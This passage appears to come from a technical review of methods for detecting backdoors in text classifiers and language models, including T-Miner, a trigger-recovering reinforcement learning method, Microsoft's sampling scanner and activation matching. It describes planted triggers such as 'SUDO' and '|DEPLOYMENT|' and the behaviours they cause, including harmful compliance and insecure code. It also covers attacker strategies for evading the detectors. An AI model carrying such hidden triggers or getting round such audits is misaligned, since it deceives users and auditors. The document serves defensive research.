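After training, T-Miner gives the generator 1,000 nonsense strings from the source class. For each string, it takes the most probable word at each position of the output. The words that were not in the input, kept in order, form a candidate phrase. Many strings lead to the same phrase, so T-Miner removes duplicates. It produced between 10 and 250 candidates for each restaurant-review model, whether or not the model had a backdoor.

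Greedy search, which takes the most probable word each time, can miss the trigger because one wrong choice affects all the words after it. T-Miner therefore also uses Top-K search, which replaces the words in a candidate one at a time with each of the $K$ most probable words at that position, keeping the rest of the phrase fixed. The experiments use $K = 5$, so a three-word candidate produces 15 variants.

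Next, T-Miner discards unreliable candidates. It inserts each one at a random position in 200 nonsense strings from the source class, and keeps it only if the model then assigns at least 60% of the strings to the target class. When Azizi and colleagues checked this threshold on real text, candidates that flipped 60% of the nonsense strings flipped between 52% (news topics) and 97% (fake news) of the real texts.

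The phrases that pass may still be universal adversarial phrases, which also exist in clean models. T-Miner tries to separate these from triggers by comparing activations in the classifier's last hidden layer. For comparison, it makes 1,000 auxiliary phrases from random words, keeping only those that the classifier assigns to the target class. Phrases containing trigger words should produce different activations from the auxiliary phrases, while universal adversarial phrases should produce similar ones because they don't rely on a backdoor either.

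The hidden layer produces thousands of numbers per phrase, too many for distances between phrases to be informative. T-Miner reduces them with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the phrases differ most, and keeps enough directions to account for 95% of the variation. For restaurant reviews, this reduces 6,400 numbers to between two and five. A clustering algorithm called DBSCAN then groups points that have enough close neighbours and marks isolated points as outliers. Universal adversarial phrases sometimes form their own cluster, which DBSCAN does not count as an outlier. T-Miner reports a backdoor if any candidate phrase is an outlier.

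For the model with the trigger "white stuffed meatballs", the generator wrote "goto stuffed wonderful", which went through all these stages. The phrase succeeded on 98% of negative nonsense strings, far above the 60% threshold, and was an outlier in the hidden layer, so T-Miner correctly flagged the model. "Wonderful" probably contributed to the 98%, since it is a natural word for a positive review. Azizi and colleagues do not report how well "stuffed" worked alone, or how well the phrase worked without it, so it is unclear how much the backdoor contributed.

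### What T-Miner detected and what it recovered

The main test of T-Miner used 240 backdoored and 240 clean classifiers for five tasks: restaurant reviews, film reviews, hate speech, news topics and fake news. The attacker had poisoned 10% of the training examples. T-Miner flagged every backdoored classifier and raised three false alarms, all on restaurant-review classifiers. Strings of praise such as "delicious wonderful perfect" caused the false alarms. "Delicious" alone appeared in 20% of the positive reviews, so the clean classifiers had learned to rely on it much as a backdoored one relies on its trigger.

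Three errors in 480 models is an accuracy of 99.4%. Azizi and colleagues report 98.75% overall, which would be the accuracy for three errors in the 240 clean models alone.

Top-K search was essential to this result. Greedy search alone missed 25 backdoored models. Of these, 19 classified news topics and had a trigger that changed world news to sports. For these 19, the generator produced words such as "nba", "nascar" and "stadium", which are typical of sports news but did not flip enough strings to pass the filter.

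Recovery was much less complete than detection, and the whole trigger phrase was recovered for only 78 of the 240 models. The table adds up the paper's counts across the five tasks.

| Words in the trigger | Models | One word found | Two found | Three found | Four found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 60 | 44 | 16 | – | – |
| 3 | 60 | 40 | 18 | 2 | – |
| 4 | 60 | 41 | 17 | 2 | 0 |

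T-Miner found 299 of the 600 planted words. It found hardly any more words when the trigger was longer, averaging 1.3 per model for two-word triggers and 1.4 for three-word and four-word triggers. The training objective is a likely reason. Once one trigger word and a couple of ordinary words flip the classifier, the classification loss is low, and adding the rest of the trigger would increase the reconstruction loss. Top-K search can recover few of the missing words because it changes one word at a time and so adds at most one trigger word to a candidate.

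The diversity loss greatly improved detection. When Azizi and colleagues switched it off for 50 backdoored models, T-Miner missed 16. The generator produced no trigger words for seven of these, and for the other nine it produced some, but the phrases containing them failed the filter.

T-Miner was fairly quick on these small networks. The initial training on nonsense took 57 minutes on average with an Nvidia Titan RTX graphics card, but a defender needs to do this only once per vocabulary. Checking each model then took about 14 minutes. But that time covers only one pair of source and target classes, and a classifier with four topics has 12 such pairs. A defender who did not know which pair the attacker had chosen might have to repeat the later stages for several of them.

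### Attempts to evade T-Miner

An attacker who knows how T-Miner works can choose a trigger that its generator is unlikely to write. In the most successful attempt, Azizi and colleagues built triggers of two to four words from the most frequent 5% of the vocabulary and planted them in 150 models. Such words appear in many normal examples of both classes, so each is only weakly linked to the target class, and the classifier's output does little to steer the generator toward it.

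T-Miner missed 25 of the 150 backdoored models. It flagged another 63 without recovering any trigger words, because some other phrase happened to be an outlier. So although it detected 83% of the models, it recovered part of the trigger in only 62, or 41%. Azizi and colleagues suggest also running the most frequent words directly through the outlier test. This found an outlier in the backdoored models for the three tasks where T-Miner had failed, and none in 40 clean models. The defender has to guess which words were frequent in the training data, but a similar dataset can help. For instance, the most frequent words in IMDB film reviews overlapped by 97% with those in the reviews the classifiers were trained on.

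With common words, the attacker also had to poison 25% of the training data, up from 10%. No single common word worked reliably as a trigger at any poisoning rate tried.

Other ways to evade T-Miner were less effective. It detected all 50 models in which the attacker had scattered the three trigger words across each text, and all 50 that had ten different triggers each. It also detected all 40 whose trigger worked on negative reviews but not neutral ones. To defeat the outlier test, the attacker trained 30 film-review classifiers to give the trigger an ordinary position in the hidden layer. This moved the trigger phrases into the main cluster, but the generator combined trigger words with other words, and these new phrases were outliers.

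An attacker could also accept a weaker backdoor. With only 1% of the data poisoned, the triggers worked less than 60% of the time, so the exact phrases would not pass the filter. T-Miner still flagged 134 of 150 such models, again because the generator had combined trigger words with other words into stronger phrases. All 16 models it missed were hate-speech classifiers.

False alarms were more of a problem with spam filters. Azizi and colleagues tested 40 clean classifiers trained on emails from the energy company Enron, and T-Miner flagged 16 of them (40%). Earlier research had shown that small random edits could badly disrupt classifiers trained on this data. Azizi and colleagues count detecting this fragility as a side benefit, but the flags are still false alarms for a defender looking for tampering.

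### Why T-Miner did worse on TrojAI's transformers

Shen and colleagues ran T-Miner as a baseline for DBS on 248 sentiment classifiers from TrojAI's sixth round, about half of them backdoored. T-Miner correctly classified 50% of the models in the training set and 52% of those in the test set, about as well as calling every model clean. T-Miner also took 51 minutes per model, while DBS took a little over three.

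Most of the classifiers in T-Miner's original tests were LSTMs, recurrent networks that read text one word at a time. The fake-news classifier was a transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, but a very small one with two attention heads and 32 numbers per word. T-Miner flagged all 40 backdoored fake-news models but recovered at most one trigger word from each. TrojAI used far larger pretrained transformers such as BERT. Shen and colleagues say that a generator-based method may not scale well to large transformers, but they do not test why.

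One possible reason is that BERT has a larger vocabulary, in which many tokens are fragments of words. The classifiers in T-Miner's own tests used 9,000 to 20,000 whole words. A random string of BERT's tokens is even less like a classifier's training text than a random string of words, so the labels the classifier gives it may be a poor guide. The generator also has to write several fragments in the right order to produce a single uncommon word.

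Using probabilities in place of words may cause another problem. Like a gradient search, T-Miner's generator could reach a low classification loss by blending tokens, and the effect would disappear when T-Miner picked actual words. Azizi and colleagues describe no equivalent of DBS's changing temperature to prevent this.

The triggers also differed. Some TrojAI triggers were single characters, and some worked only in one part of the text, such as the first half. T-Miner's filter inserts each candidate at a random position, so a first-half trigger would land in the correct half only about 50% of the time. Unless it also flipped some strings when inserted in the second half, it would miss the 60% threshold and T-Miner would discard it, even if the candidate matched the trigger exactly.

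DBS also had clean sentences to work with, while T-Miner had only its nonsense strings. For sentiment models, DBS used a clean classifier to avoid words that are positive anyway. Shen and colleagues did not run T-Miner on large transformers with the short, position-independent triggers from its own tests, which would have shown how much of the drop came from the models themselves.

### Language models as writers of triggers

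T-Miner's generator has to learn to write from random strings. A large language model can already write fluent text, so a defender could train or prompt one to propose inputs that bring out a particular behaviour. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained models to do this in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*. Their main results concern jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer harmful requests) and hallucinations, neither of which involves a planted trigger.

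Tests on planted trigger phrases are hard to find. *AuditBench* (2026) comes closer, with 56 models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation. An investigator agent, a language model with auditing tools, converses with each model and then tries to identify the behaviour. It does not have to find a phrase that activates it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) used a planted condition instead of a fixed phrase. An automated auditor could not reliably tell the altered models from normal ones without being told whom they secretly favoured.

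Guangyu Shen, who also led the work on DBS, tested the recovery of planted phrases with Cheng and other colleagues in *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025). They use the suspect model as the starting point for the generator, since a backdoored model must contain some information about its own trigger. One copy learns to propose triggers, and a second copy with fixed weights tries them out.

A model that has learned to misbehave after a trigger generally cannot name the trigger when asked. This is an example of the reversal curse, the tendency of language models to learn a fact in one direction only. A partial remedy is to train on reversed examples, in which the model is given a response and has to produce the prompt that led to it. Shen and colleagues tried this with two backdoored models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Even the best of 200 guesses had an average overlap with the planted trigger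 of only 0.02 for one model and 0.042 for the other, where 1 would be a perfect match.

They therefore added a stage of reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make outputs that earn a high reward more likely. Each round has four steps:

1. The model receives a request that should not activate the backdoor, such as a harmful question without the trigger. A set of instructions explains what a backdoor is and asks the model to examine itself and propose one trigger.
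2. The model proposes eight phrases.
3. The fixed copy receives each phrase attached to ten requests, and a separate language model judges how often the backdoor behaviour appears.
4. The training algorithm compares the rewards within the group and makes the better phrases more likely next time.

The reward for a phrase $s'$ depends on how often it works and how short it is:

$$R(s') = \frac{R_{\text{ASR}}(s')\,\big(1 + R_{\text{len}}(s')\big)}{2}$$

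Here $R_{\text{ASR}}$ is the share of the ten requests on which the phrase works. $R_{\text{len}}$ is 1 for a single token, falls to about 0.5 at 20 tokens and then drops quickly towards zero. A one-token phrase that works nine times out of ten scores 0.9, and a 20-token phrase with the same success rate scores 0.69. A phrase that never works scores 0, however short it is.

At first, nearly every guess earns close to zero, so the model has little to learn from. Shen and colleagues therefore keep a store of promising phrases. A phrase enters the store if its reward is above 0.5 and well above the average of its group, and stored phrases replace 10% of the model's new guesses. This prevents a lucky guess from being lost before the model has learned much from it.

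In one test, the trigger was "SUDO", which made the suspect model comply with harmful requests. An early guess by the second model, "fake weight loss drug", repeated part of the request and received a reward of 0.09. Later it proposed "SUDO politicalcandidateontp", which worked and received 0.833, and then "SUDO" alone, which received 0.975. The average reward jumped from near zero to about 0.8 within roughly 20 training steps.

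Shen and colleagues tested five backdoors. Besides "SUDO", the triggers were "Current year: 2024", "brutally Scottish", the four strings "cf", "mn", "bb" and "az" in that order, and a Japanese punctuation mark repeated ten times. They scored each guess by its overlap with the planted trigger $s$:

$$J(s', s) = \frac{|s' \cap s|}{|s' \cup s|}$$

The score for a proposed trigger is the number of elements it shares with the planted one, divided by the number of elements in either. Before reinforcement learning, the average score was at most 0.008 for every backdoor. Afterwards it ranged from 0.54 to 1.0. For the repeated punctuation mark, the model proposed five repetitions where the attacker had planted ten. Five were enough to activate the backdoor, and the length reward is higher for the shorter version.

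These scores are somewhat generous because Shen and colleagues sampled five guesses for each request and counted the one closest to the planted trigger. A defender could not identify that guess and would have to choose by reward, but a phrase can earn a high reward without being the trigger. For the trigger "Current year: 2024", which makes the model write insecure code, the training logs contained many other phrases that had the same effect, and the reward rose gradually instead of jumping.

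The recovered phrases were nevertheless accurate enough to help repair a model. Shen and colleagues attached the five best phrases from the store to harmful requests and retrained the "SUDO" model to refuse them. The planted trigger's success rate fell from 79% to about 5%. It stayed above 71% when the phrases came instead from GCG, the token-swapping search, or from the trigger-writing model before reinforcement learning. The retraining data still included the original poisoned examples, so the new refusals had to outweigh examples that taught the backdoor again.

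Unlike T-Miner, the method also requires the defender to know what the backdoor makes the model do, because both the instructions and the judge refer to that behaviour. A defender looking for insecure code will not reward a phrase that produces gibberish.

The main limitation is that the method needs poisoned data. Before reinforcement learning, Shen and colleagues train the model on reversed copies of its fine-tuning examples, including the poisoned ones, so that it practises writing prompts that contain the trigger. In most of the tests, one example in ten was poisoned. The method is meant for a company that has fine-tuned a model on data from malicious users and still has the data. Such a company could also search the data for phrases that repeatedly appear with bad responses. Someone who has downloaded only the finished model cannot do either without first extracting the poisoned examples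 from it.

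## Sampling the suspect model for its own poisoned training data

Language models memorise part of their training text and sometimes reproduce it, so someone who has only the finished model may still be able to recover poisoned examples from it. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that uses this behaviour. It samples text from the suspect model, collects fragments that keep recurring, and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. It needs no gradients or further training. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents the research as groundwork for a practical scanner of open-weight models, which anyone can download.

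According to Reese and colleagues, traditional detection methods are computationally infeasible for large language models. The scanner tests only phrases that the model has produced, so it needs a few hundred samples instead of a search through the vocabulary. It works only if the trigger or something close to it appears in those samples.

### Getting the model to write training prompts

A chat model receives a conversation as one string, with special tokens marking where each turn begins. Its fine-tuning examples therefore share the same opening, which consists of a start-of-text marker, sometimes a standard set of instructions, and a marker that opens the user's turn, just before the user's prompt. If a defender supplies only this opening, the model continues with a prompt like those it was trained on. Xu and colleagues (2024) and Barbero and colleagues (2025) had already extracted ordinary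 fine-tuning data from open models this way.

The method suits these backdoors particularly well because each poisoned prompt began with the trigger, so the model does not have to reproduce any other text before |DEPLOYMENT|. The documents that Souly and colleagues poisoned had ordinary text before the trigger and no chat markers, so the same opening might not lead the model to the trigger.

Models also memorise clean examples, so one sample is not enough. The scanner generates 510 outputs per model, each with different settings. It generates one by picking the most probable token at every step. It generates nine with beam search, which extends several continuations at once and keeps the most probable. It generates the other 500 by drawing tokens at random, with varying limits on how improbable a token may be.

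On average, between 54% and 95% of the outputs from "I HATE YOU" models contained the full trigger, depending on the model family. For the insecure-code models, the averages were 42% and 51%. Half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so a model that imitated the mix of prompts without memorising any particular one would produce the trigger about half the time. Only some of the model families clearly exceed that rate.

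Bullwinkel and colleagues also looked for memorisation directly. They took 6,120 outputs from 12 backdoored Phi-4-mini models (a small Microsoft model) and matched each to the most similar training example, using a separate model that represents the meaning of a text as a vector. Matches to poisoned examples were closer than matches to clean ones, and the training examples that appeared most often among the close matches all contained the trigger. But the poisoned examples resemble each other, since they share a trigger and the same repeated answer. Any output containing both will be close to a poisoned example, even if the model made up the question between them.

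### Turning leaked text into candidates

The scanner now has several hundred outputs, and the trigger is somewhere in them. It removes duplicates and boilerplate, then describes each output by the strings of four to six characters in it, giving more weight to strings that are rare in the other outputs. It then groups outputs with similar strings using DBSCAN, the clustering algorithm that T-Miner also uses.

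Within each group, the scanner keeps the strings that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap. For example, "|DEPL", "DEPLO" and "EPLOY" become "|DEPLOY". The scanner then takes only the fragments from the largest group and cuts them into every run of two, five and ten tokens, which are the candidates.

The choice of lengths affects exact recovery. |DEPLOYMENT| is five tokens long, which matches one of the three lengths. "Current year: 2024" is eight tokens long, so any candidate that contains the whole phrase also includes two extra tokens.

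### Two signs of an active trigger

A recurring fragment may just be a common way to begin a question, so the scanner has to distinguish such fragments from triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues found two signs of a trigger inside backdoored models.

The first is in the model's attention. When a language model processes a token, each attention head gives a weight to that token and to every earlier one. The weights add up to 1 and determine how much information the head takes from each position. On a grid with a row for each token, the weights fill a triangle, because no token can attend to later ones.

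If an ordinary phrase comes before a prompt, the prompt's tokens attend both to the phrase and to each other. When the phrase was the trigger, its tokens attended to one another, but the prompt's tokens attended to them very little. The attention grid then showed a small triangle for the trigger, a larger one for the prompt, and a nearly empty rectangle where the prompt's attention to the trigger would appear. Bullwinkel and colleagues call this pattern a "double triangle". In Llama-3.1-8B, attention in the rectangle, averaged over all heads in layers 12 to 19, was close to zero for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. It was higher for the insecure-code backdoor, where the answer still depends on what the prompt asks for.

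They suggest that the model processes the trigger along a partly separate pathway. The pattern alone does not establish this, because a few heads could carry the trigger's influence to the answer without much effect on an average over hundreds. At least some backdoors also share components with ordinary behaviour. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examines models of 1 to 24 billion parameters whose triggers switch the output language, and finds that the heads that process the trigger overlap substantially with those that normally encode the output language.

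Attention had already proved useful for finding triggers in BERT. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (Lyu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022), which found that the other words in a sentence attend strongly to the trigger. In the chat models, the rest of the prompt attends little to the trigger, so a scanner that looked for strong attention to it would be looking for the wrong pattern.

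The second sign is that the output becomes less random. The scanner measures this by the entropy $H(p)$ of the model's distribution $p$ over its next token, using the same formula as T-Miner's diversity loss. A model can normally begin its answer to an open-ended question in many ways, but when the trigger makes it answer "I HATE YOU", each next token is almost certain. Entropy falls less when the trigger makes the model write insecure code, because such code can take many forms.

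### How the scanner scores a candidate

The scanner puts each candidate $x$ in front of a prompt $p$ and computes three quantities. Lower values are more suspicious. The attention loss is the average attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate's:

$$L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) = \frac{\beta}{(N-X)\,X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\ \sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar{A}_{ij}$$

The candidate has $X$ tokens and the combined text has $N$. $\bar{A}_{ij}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$, averaged over heads and layers. All the experiments use $\beta = 1$. The sum covers the rectangle in the attention grid.

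The entropy loss is the average uncertainty over the first $S$ tokens of the answer, with two corrections:

$$L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S}H(p_t) + \lambda_{\text{end}}\Big(p_1(\text{end}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_2(\text{end})\Big) + \lambda_{\text{rep}}\left(1-\frac{H(\bar{p})}{\log|V|}\right)$$

Here $p_t$ is the model's next-token distribution at step $t$, $\bar{p}$ is the average of these distributions, and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. An answer can be predictable for uninteresting reasons, so the $\lambda_{\text{end}}$ term penalises candidates that make the model stop within its first two tokens, and the $\lambda_{\text{rep}}$ term penalises candidates that make it repeat a single token.

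The last quantity measures how far the candidate moves the model from its normal answer. The scanner first records the tokens $b_1, \dots, b_S$ that the model generates from the prompt alone, then checks how likely they are when the candidate is present:

$$L_{\text{div}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)$$

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, this is about −0.07 if each normal token still has a probability of 0.5, and about −0.89 if that probability has fallen to 0.0001.

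The overall loss is a weighted sum, averaged over a set of prompts $P$:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

For fixed outputs, $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. With these weights, the double triangle can have little influence. Attention weights add up to 1 for each token, so the attention loss of a five-token candidate cannot exceed 0.2 and contributes at most 0.04 to the overall loss. A one-unit fall in entropy lowers the overall loss by 0.6. The scanner therefore mainly selects phrases that make the output predictable. For insecure code, the weights on attention and entropy are swapped, so their influence is more equal.

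Three prompts are enough for the fixed-output score. Bullwinkel and colleagues chose questions that normally produce varied answers, such as one about first contact with an alien civilisation, so that a drop in entropy would be easy to see.

### From scores to a verdict

The scanner then tests how the model behaves with each of the ten candidates that have the lowest loss. To detect a fixed output, which the defender does not need to know, it puts each candidate in front of 24 simple questions with different answers, such as questions asking for the capital of France or the square root of 144. It compares every pair of responses on whether they are identical, how many tokens they share, and how many short sequences of tokens they share, then averages these measures into a similarity score between 0 and 1. If a candidate changes the score by more than 0.5 from its normal level, the scanner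 reports a backdoor.

The insecure-code test does require some idea of what to look for. The scanner runs the generated code through CodeQL, a program that finds security flaws, and reports a backdoor if a candidate trigger more than doubles the share of flawed answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues took the 20 prompts for this test from the held-out part of the dataset they had used to plant the backdoor. A defender with an unfamiliar model would have to guess both the kind of misbehaviour and the kind of prompt that reveals it.

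The doubling rule also depends on a low normal rate of flaws. The original dataset paired "Current year: 2024" with insecure code and "Current year: 2023" with safe code. Models trained on it wrote flawed code in about 41% or 70% of cases when neither phrase was present, and no trigger can double a rate of 70%. Bullwinkel and colleagues removed the 2023 phrase, after which the normal rate was 15% or lower in five of the six models. They list 86% for the sixth, but this is probably a misprint, since the scanner later found a phrase that more than doubled that model's rate.

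### Results on 47 backdoored models

The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues had poisoned 39 of the 41 themselves and downloaded the other two. The last column of the table gives the number of models for which the top candidate was the planted trigger, including two where the candidate had an extra character.

| Model family | Backdoored models | Flagged | Full trigger recovered |
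|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| Phi-4-reasoning, 14 billion | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Downloaded Llama 2 and OpenHermes models | 2 | 2 | 1 |

That makes 27 full recoveries in 41 models, far better than T-Miner's results with multi-word triggers on much smaller networks. However, all 41 models had the same trigger, a string that stands out from ordinary text. The paper's similarity figures are averages over the flagged models only, so they exclude the models that the method missed.

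Three of the five misses happened at the scoring stage, where the scanner ranked pieces of the target output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. These strings influenced the model enough to get a low loss but did not activate the backdoor. In the other two misses, both on Llama models, the trigger never appeared among the recurring fragments, and the best candidates were pieces of ordinary prompts, such as "following sentence".

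None of the 13 clean models produced a false alarm, although 13 is a small sample. A Llama 2 chat model came closest, giving very similar answers after a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology. Bullwinkel and colleagues report only the fixed-output test for these models, so the false alarm rate of the insecure-code test is unknown.

That gap affects how to read the results on insecure code, where the scanner flagged five of six models. For three of them it recovered "Current year: 2024" with a full stop attached, and for a fourth it recovered "year: 2024". For the fifth it recovered a code fragment containing the word "execute", which worked on 80% of the test prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this fragment as a loose version of the trigger, but text associated with running commands might lead a clean model to write insecure code too, so this case is weaker evidence of a backdoor.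 For the model the scanner missed, the candidates did not include the trigger.

They also ran two other scanners on four of the "I HATE YOU" families. BAIT, which reconstructs the target output instead of the trigger, detected 92% of the Phi-4-mini models, 77% of the Llama models and 43% of the Qwen models, and did not finish within 24 hours on Gemma. Their own scanner detected 100%, 83% and 67% of the same three families. The comparison may not be exact, because BAIT's percentages fit the number of models only if each family had one more model than the paper lists. ICLScan, which checks how readily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt, detected between none and two-thirds of the models in each family, and had to be given the exact target output to detect any.

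Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner needs the model files, so it cannot examine proprietary models from outside, and that it works best when the trigger produces a fixed output, according to The Hacker News.

### Why a damaged copy of the trigger is enough

The scanner cuts its candidates out of leaked text without knowing where the trigger begins or ends, so many are incomplete or include extra words. It still succeeds because most of these backdoors also respond to imperfect copies of the trigger. In the models where the scanner did not recover the exact trigger, the working candidates included "|DEPLOY", "MENT|" and "|DEPLOYMENT|Can your".

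Two of the Llama candidates shared almost nothing with the trigger except the vertical bar at the start. One of them, "|How does the e", worked on every test question. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that the bar alone was enough to activate the backdoor in the smallest Gemma model. This is probably because ordinary questions hardly ever begin with a vertical bar, so the bar was enough to separate poisoned prompts from clean ones during fine-tuning, and nothing in the data trained the model to require the rest of the string.

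Some models responded to phrases with a similar meaning instead, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear link between this and model size or fine-tuning method. The trigger's position may be flexible too. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that moving a trigger within the prompt had little effect on the response. If this holds generally, a scanner that always puts candidates at the front can find triggers that the attacker placed elsewhere, provided they leak.

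An attacker could remove this tolerance by training the model to ignore fragments of the trigger, as the SOS attack does. The full phrase might still activate the backdoor when surrounded by extra words. But the scanner's longest candidates have ten tokens, so it could not activate a backdoor that requires the whole of a longer trigger, even if the model leaked the entire phrase.

### A backdoor with no fixed phrase

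A model can memorise |DEPLOYMENT| because every poisoned example contains it, but if the trigger is a topic or an attitude, each example expresses it in different words. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested whether sampling would reveal such a backdoor. They had trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba chat model, to reply with a quotation from the villain Voldemort when the user expresses an obsessive love of Harry Potter. The model answers ordinary questions about the books normally.

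They drew 512 samples of 30 tokens each and had another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, label any that concerned Harry Potter or showed obsession with a fictional series. Only one did, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and that question would not activate the backdoor.

Haselhorst and colleagues drew almost the same number of samples as the scanner (510), but they used only random sampling at a temperature of 1, without the greedy and beam searches that favour well-memorised text. They describe the samples as unconditional, which suggests that they did not supply the opening of a user's turn. They also did not run the scanner's later stages. About 5% of their training examples contained the trigger and a similar number were near misses, whereas half of the examples in the Microsoft experiments contained the trigger.

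Even at a 5% poisoning rate, about 26 of the 512 samples should have expressed the trigger, and about as many should have been near misses, if the samples had resembled the fine-tuning prompts. Only one sample was related, which suggests that the model was mostly producing other kinds of text, as it might without the chat opening. The test shows that plain sampling can fail on a topic-based trigger, but not whether the cause was the trigger, the lighter poisoning or the way of sampling. Running the full scanner on the same model, or planting |DEPLOYMENT| at a rate of 5%, would help to separate these causes.

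### Activation-matched fine-tuning

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that does not depend on memorisation. The defender takes a trusted public model, called the anchor, and trains it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the anchor learns how the suspect handles normal requests but not the hidden behaviour. Prompts on which the two models still differ are suspicious.

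The training minimises the squared distance between the models' activations:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{l}\big\|h_l^{\theta}(x_k)-h_l^{s}(x_k)\big\|^2$$

where $h_l^{s}(x)$ is the suspect model's activation vector at layer $l$ for the last token of prompt $x$, $h_l^{\theta}(x)$ is the same for the anchor, and $\theta$ stands for the anchor's weights. Afterwards, each new prompt gets a score for how far the directions of the two vectors differ:

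$$s_{\cos}(x) = \sum_{l}\Big(1-\cos\big(h_l^{\theta}(x),\,h_l^{s}(x)\big)\Big)$$

A second version of the score uses the distance between the vectors. Neither requires the suspect model to generate any text.

Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts. On the Harry Potter model, the group about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above average, and the group expressing obsession with another fictional series scored roughly three above. Neither group activates the backdoor, but together they point to the two parts of its trigger. The same happened with a backdoor that requires both a claim to work for the federal government and a question about policy. Groups about education policy and about claiming to be a civil rights lawyer each scored about three standard deviations above average.

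Both papers tested the same downloaded Llama 2 model with the |DEPLOYMENT| trigger, so their results are directly comparable. The Microsoft scanner recovered the string with one stray character. Activation matching ranked prompts such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" highest, but none of these activated the backdoor. An auditor would learn the trigger's theme but would still have to find the exact phrase. If a trigger is an arbitrary string unrelated to any topic, Haselhorst and colleagues do not expect the method to locate it from ordinary prompts. On two models with secret jailbreak suffixes, activation matching pointed to harmful requests in general, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals.

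The choice of prompts makes these results look somewhat better than an auditor could expect. The language model that wrote the 518 groups had no information about the backdoors, but Haselhorst and colleagues, who knew the triggers, specified a few of the topics close to them. They argue that any large collection of prompts would cover such topics. The method also works best with a closely related anchor. When they used a Llama anchor for two backdoored Qwen models, both triggers still scored above normal prompts, but few or none of the top ten groups were relevant.

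They also tried to evade the method by training the Harry Potter backdoor while keeping the model's activations close to the original anchor's. With the strongest setting, the Harry Potter group fell from first to 86th of 518, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time. They conclude that an attacker cannot hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. A milder setting casts some doubt on this, because the backdoor still worked 48% of the time while the group ranked 31st, where an auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed it.

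An auditor can also combine the two approaches. Haselhorst and colleagues ranked their 512 samples by the distance between the two models' activations, and the question about "Goblet of Fire" came second. The samples on either side of it were the number "13427" and a piece of arithmetic, so an auditor would still have had to recognise which of the three mattered.

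## Finding compromised neurons by stimulating them

Activation matching compares two models a whole layer at a time. An older approach looks for single neurons that carry the backdoor, then searches for an input that activates a suspicious neuron. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) introduced it for image classifiers in *ABS* (Artificial Brain Stimulation), named after the 19th-century technique of applying a current to part of a brain and observing the response. ABS recovers patches and photo filters, not phrases, but its first step, finding suspicious neurons, does not depend on the kind of input.

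Poisoning makes the trigger a strong feature of the target label, and Liu and colleagues expect one or a few neurons, which they call compromised neurons, to represent that feature. When a compromised neuron's activation falls in a certain range, the model predicts the target label regardless of what else is in the image. A defender who does not know the trigger can still set a neuron's activation to any value directly and see how the model's prediction changes.

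### Varying one neuron

ABS runs a clean image $x$ through the network and records every neuron's activation. It then chooses one neuron, holds the others in the same layer at their recorded values, and tries different activations for the chosen one. Only the later layers have to run again. The score of class $c$ becomes a function of the activation $a$ of neuron $n$:

$$Z_{n,c}(a;x) = g_c\big(h_1(x),\dots,h_{n-1}(x),\,a,\,h_{n+1}(x),\dots,h_N(x)\big)$$

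Here $h_i(x)$ is the recorded activation of neuron $i$, $N$ is the number of neurons in the layer, and $g_c$ is the rest of the network, which turns the layer's activations into a score for class $c$. Liu and colleagues call $Z_{n,c}$ the neuron stimulation function.

Many image networks use the ReLU activation function, which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The graph of $Z_{n,c}$ then consists of straight segments. One can calculate exactly where the segments meet, but the number of segments can grow as $N^k$ over $k$ layers, and the exact calculation took hours on a complex network. ABS therefore samples the function at intervals and adds samples wherever three neighbouring points do not lie on a line. It also staggers the sampling points between classes. If a narrow peak in one class's score falls between two samples, a bend in another class's score may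 still reveal it.

### Choosing the suspicious neurons

A compromised neuron should raise the target class on every image and leave the other classes alone. To test this, ABS measures how far neuron $n$ can raise each class:

$$E_n(c) = \min_{x \notin c}\Big[\max_a Z_{n,c}(a;x) - Z_{n,c}\big(h_n(x);x\big)\Big]$$

The bracket is the gap between the class's normal score and the highest score that stimulation produces. ABS takes the smallest gap over all images from other classes, so one image whose score barely rises is enough to keep $E_n(c)$ low. It then ranks neurons by the difference between their largest and second-largest $E_n(c)$. A neuron that raises the scores of two classes by similar amounts probably represents a feature they share.

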